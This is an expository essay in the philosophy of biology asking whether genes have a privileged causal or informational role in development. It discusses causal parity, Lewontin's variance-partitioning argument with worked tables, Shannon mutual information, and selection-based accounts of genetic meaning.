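One possible answer is that they have no good reason. This answer draws on a general view of causation that goes back to John Stuart Mill. Suppose that Mary strikes a match and it lights. The match would not have lit if it had been damp or if the room had contained no oxygen, yet people call the striking the cause and treat the dryness and the oxygen as background conditions. Mill argued in 1843 that nothing in the events themselves corresponds to this distinction. People pick out one cause according to what interests them.

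Millean parity applies this view to biology. It holds that genes and other developmental factors are all causes, and that there is no deeper difference between a cause and a condition. Someone who holds this view can agree that the template and the polymerase do different chemical work, but they reject the idea that the template is therefore a cause in some fuller sense.

The philosopher Kenneth Waters, who opposes this claim, thinks it is the basic logic of parity arguments in general. He cites Jason Robert, who wrote that causal power belongs to the relations among interacting factors, not to any one class of them. But not everyone in the tradition holds this view. Griffiths, for example, told Stegmann he accepts that templates alone determine the sequence of their products when processes such as RNA editing are absent.

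Weber accepts Millean parity and does not think it weakens the case for genes. If every cause is a physical cause, then genes are the same general kind of cause as everything else in the cell, and no biological discovery could have shown otherwise. He concludes that genes may be "metaphysically ordinary" but are "biologically special". This seems right as far as it goes. Millean parity applies to the spark plug and petrol in a car just as it does to the template and polymerase in a cell, so it gives biologists no more reason to stop singling out genes than it gives mechanics to stop singling out spark plugs. As Weber (2017) notes in *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology*, some defenders of gene-centred research grant parity as a point of metaphysics and argue only that concentrating on genes has been a fruitful way to do research. Waters goes further and argues that there is a real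 difference between causes and conditions, which depends on which factors actually vary in a population.

In 1999, Lisa Gannett took a more radical position than Mill's. She argued that scientists single out genes as causes for practical rather than theoretical reasons. These included the effectiveness of medical treatments and the stake that molecular geneticists have in keeping attention on genes. Her remarks suggest a view that Stegmann calls "Millean capriciousness", on which the choice of "the" cause depends entirely on interests that can shift at any time. On this view, a new generation of ambitious enzymologists could call the polymerase "the" cause simply because it suited them.

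Stegmann's argument against the parity thesis depends on what one is trying to explain. Suppose an adenine has just joined the new strand. It would not have done so without the thymine opposite or without the polymerase, so up to this point the two are equal. But suppose the question is why the cell added an adenine *rather than* a guanine. If the template had had a cytosine at that position, the cell would have added a guanine, whereas a different molecule of the same polymerase would still have added an adenine.

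The rules of base pairing also help to explain why the new strand has adenine at that position. If thymine paired with thymine, the new strand would have had a thymine there. But the rules stay the same all along the molecule, whereas the template's bases change from one position to the next. Stegmann infers that biologists choose the factor that best explains the contrast they are interested in and that also varies.

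He slightly overstates it when he says that the polymerase makes no difference to which base goes in, because some polymerases make many more copying errors than others. But an error-prone polymerase only scatters mistakes through the copy and does not supply an alternative sequence. A more serious limit is that someone has to choose which contrast to explain. A biologist who asks why one cell copies its DNA faster than another may well find the answer in the polymerase. Interests therefore still affect which question people ask, as Mill would have expected, but they don't determine the answer.

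Weber objects to Gannett on different grounds. Even if biotechnology companies are interested in genes because genes make money, one still has to explain why genes are so useful to them. He thinks the explanation must lie in what genes do, particularly in their stability and how easily they can multiply in a laboratory. This is a good reply to the idea that the interest in genes is arbitrary, but it does not show that genes matter most in development, since something can be convenient to work with without being especially important in an embryo.

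### Why joint causes often have no shares

Calling all causes equal doesn't mean that they contribute equal amounts, because there are often no separate amounts to compare. Lewontin explains why in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006). If two men lay bricks to build a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of brick. Lewontin thinks it even more absurd to say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his environment.

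Geneticists usually respond by changing the question. They ask how much of the *variation* in height within a population goes with differences in genotype, and how much with differences in environment. The standard method is the analysis of variance, which breaks down each individual's distance from the population average as follows:

Y − μ = (G − μ) + (E − μ) + GE + e

Y is the individual's score and μ is the average for the whole population. G is the average for everyone with the same genotype, and E is the average for everyone in the same environment. The first two terms on the right are the main effects of genotype and environment. GE is the interaction, which is the effect of that combination of genotype and environment beyond the two main effects, and e covers measurement error and chance. The variance is the average squared distance of scores from μ, and the method divides it among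 these terms.

The smallest possible example of what can go wrong has the same crossing pattern as the two types of plant whose heights responded in opposite ways to temperature.

| | Environment A | Environment B |
|---|---|---|
| Genotype 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Genotype 2 | 20 | 10 |

Suppose the two genotypes are equally common and each is split evenly between the two environments. The population, each genotype and each environment all average 15, so neither genotype nor environment has a main effect. But every organism scores either 5 above or 5 below the average, so the variance is 25, all of which counts as interaction.

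Now suppose that 90% of the organisms live in A. In a population of 100, there are 45 of each genotype in A and 5 of each in B. Genotype 1 averages (45 × 10 + 5 × 20) ÷ 50 = 11, and genotype 2 averages (45 × 20 + 5 × 10) ÷ 50 = 19. Each is 4 away from the population average of 15, so the main effect of genotype has a variance of 4² = 16. Both environments still average 15, so environment has no main effect. The total variance is still 25, because every organism is still 5 away from the average. Genotype therefore accounts for 16 ÷ 25, or 64%, of the variance, and interaction for the other 36%.

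The two calculations differ only in where the organisms live. If p is the proportion living in A, genotype accounts for (2p − 1)² of the variance, which is zero when the organisms are evenly split between the environments and about 96% when 99 in 100 live in A. Likewise, if the organisms are evenly split between the environments but 90% have genotype 1, environment accounts for 64% of the variance and genotype for none.

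Lewontin wrote the paper during the controversy over the psychologist Arthur Jensen's claims about the inheritance of IQ. Shen and Feldman (2022), in *Diversity and its causes*, discuss it as part of his long campaign against biological determinism. Jensen had explained genetic variance as the variation that would remain if everyone had the same environment. The table shows why Lewontin called this a mistake. With 90% of the organisms in environment A, the genetic variance is 16, but if all of them move to A, half score 10 and half score 20, so the variance is 25.

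A statement such as "genotype accounts for 64% of the variance" describes a population in its present circumstances. It does not measure how strongly genes affect the trait. In the evenly split population, genotype accounts for none of the variance, yet exchanging one genotype for the other would change every organism's score by 10. Genes can therefore be important even when the figure is low, and changing the environment could have a large effect even when it is high.

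The arithmetic also doesn't support the idea that genes and environments contribute *equally*, because a trait that can't be divided into shares can't be divided equally. The table contains no information about templates or polymerases, and it would work the same way if its rows were two diets and its columns two temperatures, so it can't show whether genes have a special role in building an organism.

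The table also can't show how often real traits behave like this. Lewontin allowed one exception, in which the difference between genotypes is the same in every environment. The percentages then still depend on how much each factor varies, but the method does recover the effect of changing the genotype. He doubted that this exception was common, citing Dobzhansky and Spassky's measurements of how well fruit-fly larvae with different chromosomes survived at 16.5, 21 and 25.5 degrees. A few chromosomes did badly at all three temperatures, but most did better at some than at others, and many of the lines crossed when survival was plotted against temperature. Nobody can produce such a graph for human intelligence, because nobody can raise the same human genotype in a range of environments.

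Other researchers have since refined the argument. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's examples do not keep effects distinct from measurable factors. The same is true of the table above. "Environment A" is a label for a place where organisms score in a certain way, and a researcher would still need to find out whether the soil, the light or something else made the difference. *R. A. Fisher, Lancelot Hogben, and the origin(s) of genotype-environment interaction* (2008) distinguishes statistical interaction from developmental interaction. The 36% in the table is statistical interaction. A population could have no statistical interaction even if genes and environment worked together at every step in building each organism.

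Geneticists can also divide the variance differently. *Partitioning the phenotypic variance of reaction norms*, a recent proposal, separates the variance that comes from the average response to the environment from the variance that comes from genetic differences in that response. In the evenly split population the average response is flat, so this method would attribute the whole variance of 25 to genetic differences, while the ordinary method attributes none of it to genotype. Both results are correct because the methods measure different things.

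### Against a division into two kinds

Griffiths and Knight identified a different claim as their real position. They accepted that DNA does things that chemical gradients in the egg or early learning do not, but denied that these differences justify the "metaphysical distinctions" people base on them. Stegmann calls this the no-dichotomies view. Its target is the view that several contrasts all separate genes from everything else. On that view, genes carry information, copy themselves and control development, while everything else supplies material, does not replicate and is under the genes' control.

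Griffiths and Gray grant that genes have a unique role as templates for proteins, but deny that this makes genes the source of an organism's form and everything else mere matter. In "Three Ways to Misunderstand Developmental Systems Theory" (2005), as Stegmann reports, they again criticized "grand, metaphysical distinctions". The no-dichotomies view is therefore consistent with the fact that the template fixes the sequence of a new strand while the polymerase does not. It doesn't follow that a mother's licking or the temperature of a nest plays the same role in development as the polymerase plays in making the strand.

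Even if all biologists accept interactionism, this dichotomy isn't necessarily a straw man too, because interactionists can agree that both sides are necessary and still assign all the control to one of them. As recently as October 2026, Nicholson (2026), in *The Organism as a System*, listed "genocentrism" among four doctrines he considers deeply entrenched in biology.

Whether the no-dichotomies view is true depends on what the contrasts mean. For example, biologists often say that a gene "controls" development when it has very large effects. In fruit flies, the gene *eyeless* sets off a cascade of around 2,500 other genes that the fly needs to form an eye. But the temperature at which a turtle's egg develops can determine the animal's sex, and water fleas grow into a different form when predators are nearby. If control means having large effects, many things besides genes also control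 development.

Stegmann also describes a narrower kind of control, which he illustrates with an early automatic loom. The holes in a set of punched cards, rather than the previous step, determined what the loom did at each step. A DNA template controls the order of bases in the same way, whereas the polymerase does the same thing at every step. Stegmann leaves open how many non-genetic factors exercise control of this kind. If none do, genes would be special in one important respect, but they still would not be the only things that control development in the broader sense.

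It is also unclear how many non-genetic carriers of information the parity thesis requires. One would refute the claim that *only* genes carry information, but a defender of gene privilege could reply that genes carry nearly all of it, and that a few exceptions do not make genes and other factors equal. The disagreement would then be about how much information each carries, which is more useful to argue about than whether the division is absolute.

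Informational parity is the part of the no-dichotomies view that has attracted the most attention. It is the claim that if an account of information implies that genes carry information about development, it also implies that some non-genetic factors do. Someone can accept this conditional and still think that no such account succeeds. The claim is only about some non-genetic factors, so it can be true even though the polymerase carries no information about the order of bases. Whether it is true depends on what "information" means, and philosophers have proposed several different meanings.

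### One role at a time

Distributive parity, the last of Stegmann's versions, is the claim that every kind of contribution genes make is also made by some non-genetic factor, and vice versa. It compares particular roles rather than drawing broad contrasts. Unlike causal indistinctness, it does not require the template and the polymerase to play the same role. It requires only that something other than a gene play the template's role, perhaps in another cell or another species.

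Stegmann rejects the second half of the thesis, that genes play every role other factors play. Certain enzymes, for example, attach phosphate or methyl groups to other molecules, and no gene does this. The first half, that other factors play every role genes play, is harder to assess because genes share almost all their roles or almost none, depending on how loosely the roles are described. Griffiths and Gray point out that a cell needs existing membranes as templates for assembling new ones, so DNA isn't the cell's only template. But a membrane does not fix the order of a long chain of different units, one by one, as a strand of DNA does.

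No developmental systems theorist seems to have defended distributive parity in full. In their 2005 paper, Griffiths and Gray said DNA has a "distinctive set of roles" and that other factors sometimes perform the important roles. Karola Stotz gave examples the following year. Splicing factors affect the sequence of RNA, chemical marks on DNA can pass to offspring, and proteins and signals from the environment regulate genes. These examples support the modest claim that genes share several of their important roles with other factors, and Stegmann agrees that the theorists were right to draw attention to them.

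Weber instead listed 18 roles that DNA plays and suggested that a few of them may belong to DNA alone. For example, destroying a single DNA molecule can kill a cell, whereas a cell usually has many copies of any given protein and can make more. Stegmann thinks these roles are probably unique but that a counterexample might still turn up. He considers Weber's other conclusion, that nothing else has the same *combination* of roles, well supported.

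That conclusion refutes the claim that nothing distinguishes genes from other developmental resources. It gives less support to the claim that genes control development, because almost any resource, including DNA polymerase and mother's milk, has a unique combination of roles if the roles are listed in enough detail. A defender of gene privilege needs to explain why DNA's combination matters more than the others. Weber's explanation is that genes can pass changes on through many generations, but this is mainly a point about heredity and evolution. According to *Philosophical issues in experimental biology*, a review of the book in which the list appears, he largely agrees with developmental systems theorists that genes have no causal primacy in development.

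## Do genes carry more information than other causes, if information means correlation?

In its simplest sense, information is correlation. Smoke carries information about fire because anyone who sees smoke can predict a fire, even if the prediction sometimes fails and nobody intended the smoke as a signal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Information* (2007) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about past climates although the tree makes no use of it. Genes also carry this kind of information about traits, since the chromosomes in a fertilised mammalian egg predict the sex of the adult. Informational parity then depends on whether other causes of development also predict traits, though a defender of genes can still ask how well they predict them.

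### Measuring information in bits

In 1948 the American mathematician Claude Shannon published a theory of communication that provides a way to measure such correlations. It starts with uncertainty. If a variable X can take several values x, each with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where Σ means adding up the terms for all the values. The unit is the bit. A fair coin has two outcomes with a probability of ½ each, and since log₂ ½ = −1, its entropy is 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only about 0.47 bits, because guessing "heads" is usually right. A two-headed coin has none.

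Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin out of sight and announces the result. If the friend is always right, the announcement carries 1 bit about the coin. If the friend is wrong one time in ten, a listener who hears "heads" still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the announcement carries about 0.53 bits. If the friend says "heads" every time, the announcement carries no information. Mutual information measures how well one thing predicts another, so a friend who always names the wrong side also conveys a full bit, because a listener who knows about the habit can work out the result.

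Mutual information is also symmetrical. The coin predicts the announcement exactly as well as the announcement predicts the coin, and likewise an organism's traits carry as much information about its genes as its genes do about its traits. Mutual information alone therefore can't justify the claim that information passes only from genes to traits.

### Swapping the source and the channel

Griffiths and Gray argued in 1994 that correlation can't single out genes either, and Griffiths (2001), in *Genetic Information*, restates the argument using the example of an old television. During a football broadcast, the picture carries information about events in the stadium only as long as the aerial and the set work as usual. These are channel conditions, the factors that must stay fixed for one thing to carry information about another. If a crow lands on the aerial and the picture flickers, viewers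 treat the flicker as interference. But a television engineer wants to know about the aerial. Stations used to broadcast an unchanging test card so that an engineer could attribute any change on the screen to the equipment. The broadcast was then a channel condition, and the equipment was the source that the picture carried information about.

Applied to development, the argument runs as follows.

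1. One thing carries information about another only while certain channel conditions stay fixed.
2. If all the other developmental resources stay fixed and genes vary, the differences between organisms carry information about their genes.
3. If genes stay fixed and some other resource varies, the differences carry information about that resource.
4. The correlations themselves do not make one factor the source and the other a channel condition. That depends on what an investigator holds fixed.
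5. So correlation gives no reason to say that genes carry information about development and other resources do not.

In the table of two genotypes and two environments, genotype 1 scored 10 in environment A and 20 in environment B, while genotype 2 scored 20 in A and 10 in B. The next table gives the mutual information between each factor and the score, with the two values of a factor equally common unless noted.

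| What varies | Genotype alone | Environment alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genotype only | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Environment only | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Both | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Both, with 90% of organisms in A | 0.53 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Genotype alone predicts an organism's score when every organism lives in environment A, and environment alone predicts it when every organism has genotype 1. If both factors vary evenly, half of the organisms with each genotype score 10 and half score 20, so genotype alone doesn't help predict the score. Neither does environment alone, but the two together predict it perfectly.

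In the last row, genes do carry more information than the environment. An organism with genotype 1 scores 10 nine times in ten, so its genotype is as reliable as the friend who is wrong one time in ten. But mutual information, like a share of the variance, depends on how organisms are distributed across genotypes and environments.

*Developmental Synergistic Information* (Rama 2026) builds a theory on the pattern in the third row. In one example, a cancer develops only when exactly one of two genes is active. Each gene alone carries 0 bits about the cancer, and the two together carry 1. Rama calls this "synergistic" information and offers it as a formal version of Oyama's thesis that information arises during development. It expresses the modest reading of that thesis, on which the effect of one resource depends on the others. But the bolder reading, that the information does not exist beforehand,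 does not follow, since anyone who knew at the start which genes would be active would already have the whole bit. And because both causes in this example are genes, synergy alone doesn't count against gene privilege.

Some prominent defenders of genetic information have accepted the argument about sources and channels. The biologist John Maynard Smith told a congress in 1996 that biologists use "information" more or less as information theory does. In a 2000 article, Griffiths reports, he conceded that in this sense genes and environments both carry information. A gene for achondroplasia, a form of dwarfism, carries information about short limbs, but a baby's environment also carries information about growth, since a malnourished baby will be underweight. Dickins (2023), in *The Role of Information in Evolutionary Biology*, describes a diagram from the same article in which Maynard Smith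 labels the laws of physics and the local environment "channel conditions". Maynard Smith took changes in the environment to add noise but no information. A nutritionist comparing identical twins raised on different diets would instead treat diet as the source and genes as channel conditions. Maynard Smith saw that correlation could not justify his labels, so he appealed to natural selection.

The argument does not show that all causes carry *equal* amounts of information. A cause with only two states can carry at most 1 bit about anything. A stretch of DNA ten bases long has 4¹⁰ (1,048,576) possible sequences, so it could carry up to 20 bits if all were equally common. Some of those bits may make no difference to a trait, so to show that genes usually carry far more information than other causes, biologists would have to measure the amounts for particular traits and populations.

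### Can a standard environment single out genes?

Someone who wants to stop the swap could argue that biology itself fixes the channel conditions. In "The Return of the Gene" (1988), Sterelny and Kitcher proposed that, roughly, a gene variant is "for" a trait if replacing it with an alternative would change that trait in standard environments. The biologist Richard Dawkins had similarly argued that to find a gene for reading, it would be enough to find a gene with a variant that causes dyslexia. Nobody learns to read in a society without writing, whatever their genes, but where children go to school, the variant a child has affects their reading. On this proposal, schools and books are part of the standard environment, and the gene makes the difference in reading.

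It is hard to say which environment counts as standard. Developmental systems theorists objected to defining it as the most common one, because most acorns rot, and an acorn's genes would then seem to code for rotting.

As stated, the reply is slightly unfair, because Sterelny and Kitcher's definition concerns the differences that gene variants make. Where every acorn rots, replacing one variant with another does not change the outcome, so the variants are not for rotting, but they are not for any feature of oak trees either. A variant that gives a grown oak more deeply lobed leaves has no effect where no acorn ever produces a leaf. If "standard" means "most common", oaks have hardly any genes for the features of oaks, which is at least as bad a result as having genes for rotting.

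A better definition counts an environment as standard if it resembles those in which the organism's ancestors grew up and reproduced. That excludes the places where acorns rot without mentioning genes, so "standard" need not favour genes from the start. But ancestry can pick out standard genes in the same way, as those that successful ancestors carried. A biologist can then hold the standard genes fixed and ask what difference the environment makes. Crocodile eggs, for example, develop into males at intermediate nest temperatures and into females at extreme ones. Relative to standard crocodile genes, an intermediate temperature is "for" being male in the same sense that a gene variant can be "for" lobed leaves.

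To block this result, one would have to require that only non-genetic factors serve as the background, which *does* favour genes from the outset. The proposal defends the phrase "a gene for" well, since biologists can use it without implying that the gene acts alone. But it doesn't show that only genes can be "for" a trait. Kitcher may not have wanted it to, since Griffiths lists him among those who accept parity for information in the sense of correlation.

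### DNA as a message between generations

Bergstrom and Rosvall (2008), in *The transmission sense of information*, object that philosophers took a measure of correlation from Shannon and ignored the problem he was trying to solve, which was how to package a message so that it arrives quickly and intact. Mann (2023) likewise describes communication theory as measuring the costs and benefits of representation. A message can be sent across time as well as space. Someone who copies a song onto a compact disc can post it to a friend or keep it in a drawer to play years later, and the mathematics is the same in both cases. Engineers use the same error-correcting codes for discs as for pictures from deep space.

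Bergstrom and Rosvall argue that in biology the message passes from parent to offspring. Philosophers had been looking at the relation between an organism's genes and its traits, which corresponds to playing the disc. Geneticists use "transmission" for inheritance, which corresponds to sending it. Bergstrom and Rosvall therefore propose a "transmission sense" of information, in which an object conveys information if its function is to use its sequence to reduce the uncertainty of an agent that observes it. An object's function is roughly the effect for which natural selection favoured it, and the agent can be as simple as a cell.

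The condition about function excludes many correlations. For example, most people of European descent carry a variant near the lactase gene that allows adults to digest milk. A long stretch of DNA around the variant differs unusually little from person to person, from which geneticists infer that the variant spread quickly under strong selection. They can detect this pattern only by comparing many people's DNA, which no cell does. The pattern is therefore evidence of selection for geneticists, as smoke is evidence of fire, but it is not information in the transmission sense.

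DNA itself seems to meet the condition easily. It stores a lot of sequence in a tiny space, is simple to copy, can be extended to any length, and is stable and chemically inert. Laboratories can make millions of copies by repeatedly heating and cooling a little DNA with enzymes and raw materials. Bergstrom and Rosvall compare this to putting a hard drive in a water bath and taking out millions of identical drives.

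These features could have been a lucky accident of chemistry. Shea (2013), in *Inherited Representations are Read in Development*, points to better evidence that selection has improved DNA as a means of inheritance. Even single-celled organisms, which have no other body cells to protect, have machinery that proofreads and repairs their DNA.

Selection also appears to have tuned the genetic code. Bergstrom and Rosvall explain the advantage with Morse code, which represents letters by short and long pulses. The common letters E and T take one pulse each, while the rare letters Q and J take four. Morse could shorten messages this way only because he could assign any signal to any letter, which he could not have done with pictures in place of letters.

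Cells have a similar freedom, because an adaptor molecule links each codon to its amino acid, and a different adaptor could have linked that codon to a different one. Natural selection seems to have shaped the code to limit the harm from errors. Common mistakes in reading a codon tend to substitute a chemically similar amino acid, and Bergstrom and Rosvall call the code "one-in-a-million" in this respect. If proteins copied themselves directly, as in a thought experiment by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, organisms might look much the same, but selection would have no code to shape.

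All this makes a good case that DNA is an adaptation for storing and passing on sequences, but a weaker one that Shannon's mathematics supplies the direction of the message. Bergstrom and Rosvall rely on the data processing inequality, a theorem that says information about a source can be lost along a chain but never gained. Suppose Peter glimpses a fair coin and misreads it one time in ten, and Paul mishears Peter's report equally often. Peter has 0.53 bits of information about the coin and Paul only 0.32. But the theorem also holds in reverse. Peter's report carries 0.53 bits about what Paul heard, and the coin only 0.32. The chain has a direction because Peter and Paul want to know about the coin. In the biological case, the direction has to come from the notion of function.

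Stegmann (2013), in *On the 'transmission sense of information'*, questions both halves of the definition. He finds it unclear what reducing a cell's uncertainty means. It might mean mutual information, as when researchers calculated that a single visual neuron in a fly carries about 80 bits per second about a moving pattern, without knowing how the neuron encodes it. Or it might mean a change in how probable the agent takes some state of the world to be, which would have to be measured differently. Stegmann also thinks the condition about function excludes too much. Vervet monkeys that overhear starlings' alarm calls learn that an eagle is near, even though informing monkeys is not the function of those calls.

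This is a fair complaint about a general test for biological information. It matters less to the parity argument, where the definition is meant to leave things out. But it shows which part of the definition separates DNA from nest temperature. Temperature can reduce uncertainty about a crocodile's sex as well as any gene could, and it fails the test only because it does not exist in order to inform anybody.

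Godfrey-Smith, one of several philosophers who wrote commentaries on the proposal, agrees in *Sender-Receiver Systems Within and Between Organisms* (2012) that cells have a clear mechanism for reading DNA but denies that anyone sends the message. He argues that mutations happen, some organisms leave more offspring than others, and sequences worth reading accumulate, but evolution "is just something that happens", not a sender. He calls the genome an "evolve-read" memory, in contrast to a write-read memory such as a diary, which someone writes in and later reads. He thinks chemical marks and other epigenetic systems, which affect how cells use their genes, do have senders. If so, some non-genetic systems fit Shannon's picture of a sender and a receiver better than genes do.

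This objection does not undermine the main claim about DNA. Godfrey-Smith accepts that cells are adapted to retain the sequence, especially when they divide, and the definition requires a function and a reader but no author. The objection does count against the image of parents telling their offspring how to live, because parents did not compose the sequence they pass on and, in his view, a cell reads from it how to make useful proteins.

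### From inheritance back to development

Bergstrom and Rosvall grant that there is "a good case" for parity between genes and environment in development, but they say that parity disappears in transmission between generations. Their own examples are less clear-cut. Some chemical marks on DNA count as information in their transmission sense, and air temperature does not. Membranes and birds' nests are doubtful cases, because informing offspring is not their main function and they can carry very little information compared with DNA. The transmission sense therefore separates things that exist to transmit information from things that do not, and genes are not the only things in the first group.

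Their account does refute the idea that the observer always decides what counts as source and what counts as channel, because where selection has built something for storage and copying, there is a fact about what the message is. But this doesn't mean the message has a special role in building the organism. A compact disc, unlike its player, exists to carry music, but we can't tell from that how much of what a listener hears depends on the player. Lehrman and Oyama both warned against inferring a special role in development from a special role in evolution.

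Shea once conceded this point but now argues that developing organisms do read the information that selection has stored in their genes. Ostriches hatch with calluses where their skin will later rub against the ground. Skin normally forms calluses in response to friction, but the embryo has not yet experienced any. Waddington proposed in 1942 that selection favoured gene variants that start the process early. These variants now correlate with where the bird's skin will rub, and the embryo responds to them much as adult skin responds to friction.

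Genetic and environmental cues can control the same trait. In some aphids, signs that the host plant is deteriorating determine whether certain females develop wings, while a genetic difference determines whether some males do. In 2006 Olof Leimar and colleagues modelled the evolution of a developmental switch that could depend on an environmental cue, a genetic one or both. Selection gave more weight to whichever cue better predicted the conditions the organism would face, and in some circumstances the best switch used both. Strong selection and restricted movement of genes between different habitats made the genetic cue more reliable.

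Shea uses this symmetry to argue that biologists who are willing to say that an aphid reads a cue in its surroundings should be equally willing to say that it reads one in its genes. The argument is persuasive, but it gives genes only equal standing with environmental cues. It also limits how far parity extends. A nutrient that every ostrich embryo has always received is necessary for its skin, but it is not a cue, because ostriches never evolved different responses to its presence and absence. The chemical traces of predators are a cue for water fleas, which grow defensive armour when they detect them. If predators became so common that every water flea grew armour, the armour would look like a trait fixed by genes, and we could tell the difference only from the history of the lineage.

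## Do genes carry instructions or meaning that other causes lack?

Correlation cannot distinguish a failure from a success. Around 1960, many women who took the drug thalidomide early in pregnancy had children with very short or missing limbs. The drug had not caused mutations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the genes involved in building limbs were present and active, but the embryos could not use them normally. Correlation records only that embryos with these genes grew short limbs when exposed to the drug and ordinary limbs otherwise, which gives no reason to call either outcome a mistake. It is natural to say more than this, that the genes carried instructions for ordinary limbs and that development failed to carry them out. An instruction can go unfulfilled because it has content, which specifies what is supposed to happen even when it does not. Philosophers call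 information with this kind of content semantic.

Oyama and Griffiths think that talk of genetic information tends to shift from correlation to this stronger sense. Suppose biologists find that men with a certain gene variant are more likely to be gay. That correlation might disappear in another population, but an instruction keeps its meaning when circumstances change. Griffiths pointed out in 2001 that people who think of the variant as an instruction will take it to be an instruction to be gay even in a straight man, as if his development had departed from a plan. Oyama also objects that such talk treats the finished trait as if it were already in the egg. Saying that a baby's genome contains instructions for language does not explain how a child who cannot speak becomes one who can.

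These are good reasons not to infer instructions from correlations, but they do not rule out a direct defense of the stronger claim that genes have semantic content.

### Selection in place of an author

Maynard Smith, who had designed aircraft before he became a biologist, tried to do so. Since correlation could not single out genes, Maynard Smith (2000), in *The Concept of Information in Biology*, argues for a narrower use of the word "information":

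1. A dark cloud and a weather forecast can both predict rain. The forecast has the form it has because it conveys that information, whereas the cloud would be dark anyway.
2. Biologists should reserve the word for things that resemble the forecast in this respect.
3. DNA resembles the forecast although nobody wrote it. Out of many possible sequences, natural selection preserved those that led to useful proteins. Selection therefore plays the part of the person who puts a message into code.
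4. The content of a sequence is the effect for which selection preserved it.
5. A drought or a cold spell does not have the form it has because of its effects on organisms, so it carries no information in this sense.

Maynard Smith supported the third step with a board game called Fox and Geese, in which four geese try to corner a fox. An engineer gives the geese some rules, such as keeping in line and not leaving gaps, and uses a string of ones and zeros to set how much weight each rule has. The engineer starts with random strings, keeps the ones that play best, copies them with random changes and repeats this until a string beats every fox. If the engineer had written the winning string by hand, nobody would object to saying it contained instructions. Maynard Smith argued that since nobody could tell an evolved string from a written one by looking at the string and the moves it produces,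 the evolved one contains instructions too.

This makes it plausible that selection can take the place of an author. But a string such as 0110101 means nothing without the rules and the computer that applies them, and the engineer supplied both. Maynard Smith acknowledged that his models do not explain where the rules come from. He thought that in organisms they come from physics, chemistry and general facts about cells, such as that cells divide and can signal to their neighbours.

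Dickins uses such passages to argue that Maynard Smith never thought of genes as complete instructions and that critics have misread him. For Dickins, information is a relation between data and the context that uses them, so DNA is informative only in a suitable cell. This view fits what Maynard Smith wrote about rules better than it fits his description of environmental changes as noise.

Maynard Smith also held that the link between a gene and its effect is arbitrary, like the link between a word and what it names. The pairing of codons with amino acids is arbitrary, and he found the same feature in the control of genes, where the biologist Jacques Monod had called it "gratuity". In certain bacteria, a protein called a repressor attaches to the genes for digesting the sugar lactose and keeps them switched off. When lactose is present, it binds to a different part of the repressor and changes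 the protein's shape, so that the repressor detaches from the DNA. Because the two binding sites are separate, evolution could have produced a repressor that responded to maltose instead. The link is not arbitrary for an enzyme that digests lactose, because the enzyme's effect depends directly on its fit with the sugar. Maynard Smith concluded that genes and regulatory proteins carry information but enzymes do not.

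However, arbitrariness is a poor way to single out genes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that almost any cause looks arbitrary if enough steps separate it from its effect, because changing one of those steps would have produced a different effect. In Monod's own example, lactose comes from the bacterium's surroundings, yet its link to the genes it switches on is as arbitrary as any in biology. If lactose still carries no message, that must be because selection did not produce it to carry one. So the argument depends on a history of selection, which other things besides genes also have.

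### Functions without messages

Maynard Smith had in mind what philosophers call teleosemantic information, which is content that something has because selection favoured it for certain effects or for being read in a certain way. Griffiths pointed out in his 2001 reply that selection has also favoured non-genetic resources for their effects on development. If evolved function is enough for content, some of these resources have it too, and informational parity holds.

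The number of non-genetic causes that have evolved functions in development depends on what counts as inherited. Shea (2011), in *Developmental Systems Theory Formulated as a Claim about Inherited Representations*, distinguishes two answers in Griffiths's paper. The broad one includes any biological mechanism that makes offspring resemble their parents. The more conservative one covers features of the egg, other than its DNA sequence, that, when altered, produce heritable differences in all the cells descended from it. Either answer refutes the claim that only genes have evolved functions in development.

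A second problem would remain even if genes were the only developmental resource with an evolved function. Legs are for walking, but they do not represent walking or instruct anyone to walk. A heart that fails to pump has malfunctioned, but it does not carry an instruction to pump. So evolved function explains how something can malfunction, but not why it would carry a message.

In 1996 Sterelny, Kelly Smith and Michael Dickison proposed limiting semantic content to things that selection favoured for their role in *development*, which includes genes but not legs. They accepted that any non-genetic factor with a similar history also has semantic content. The restriction excludes some things that biologists readily call messages, such as prolactin, a hormone that prompts the breasts to make milk but has no specifically developmental function. Yet it also seems to include too much. A mallard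 embryo's peeping helps to produce its later preference for the mallard call, and a mother rat's licking helps to build her sons' nervous systems. Both may well have evolved partly for those effects, but that alone does not make them instructions.

In 2001, Sterelny took a different approach and asked which developmental resources are like DNA in allowing a lineage to accumulate adaptations. He treated the transfer of information as a separate matter, and he did not count passing on a sample, such as some of a parent's gut bacteria, as sending a message. Shea replies that a sample can also be a message, as when a baker who is asked what is good today answers by handing over a slice of cake. This example shows only that samples *can* have content. Most insects that put bacteria into their eggs are presumably supplying the bacteria without sending a message.

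### A code that stops at the protein

Godfrey-Smith argued in 2000 that genes code for the order of amino acids in proteins and for nothing else. Griffiths accepted this claim the next year. Their reasons concern how cells make proteins rather than why proteins evolved. A fixed rule pairs codons with amino acids, which are a quite different kind of molecule. The rule works for codons in any order, so a cell can translate a sequence that no organism has ever had. A specific mechanism, the ribosome with its adaptor molecules, applies the rule.

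On this account, genes have something that other causes of development lack, so informational parity fails. The nearest thing to an exception is the messenger RNA that a mother puts into her eggs, which is copied from her genes. Maynard Smith would have found the account too narrow, because he thought talk of information would be just as appropriate in Godfrey-Smith's imagined world of self-copying proteins, where selection operates but there is no code.

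This privilege does not extend far, though. Suppose an order to a brickyard specifies the colour of every brick in a delivery, and builders always make a certain house from such deliveries. The order is one of the causes of the house, but it is still an order for bricks. Similarly, a gene codes for a protein that may help build an eye, but it does not follow that the gene codes for an eye.

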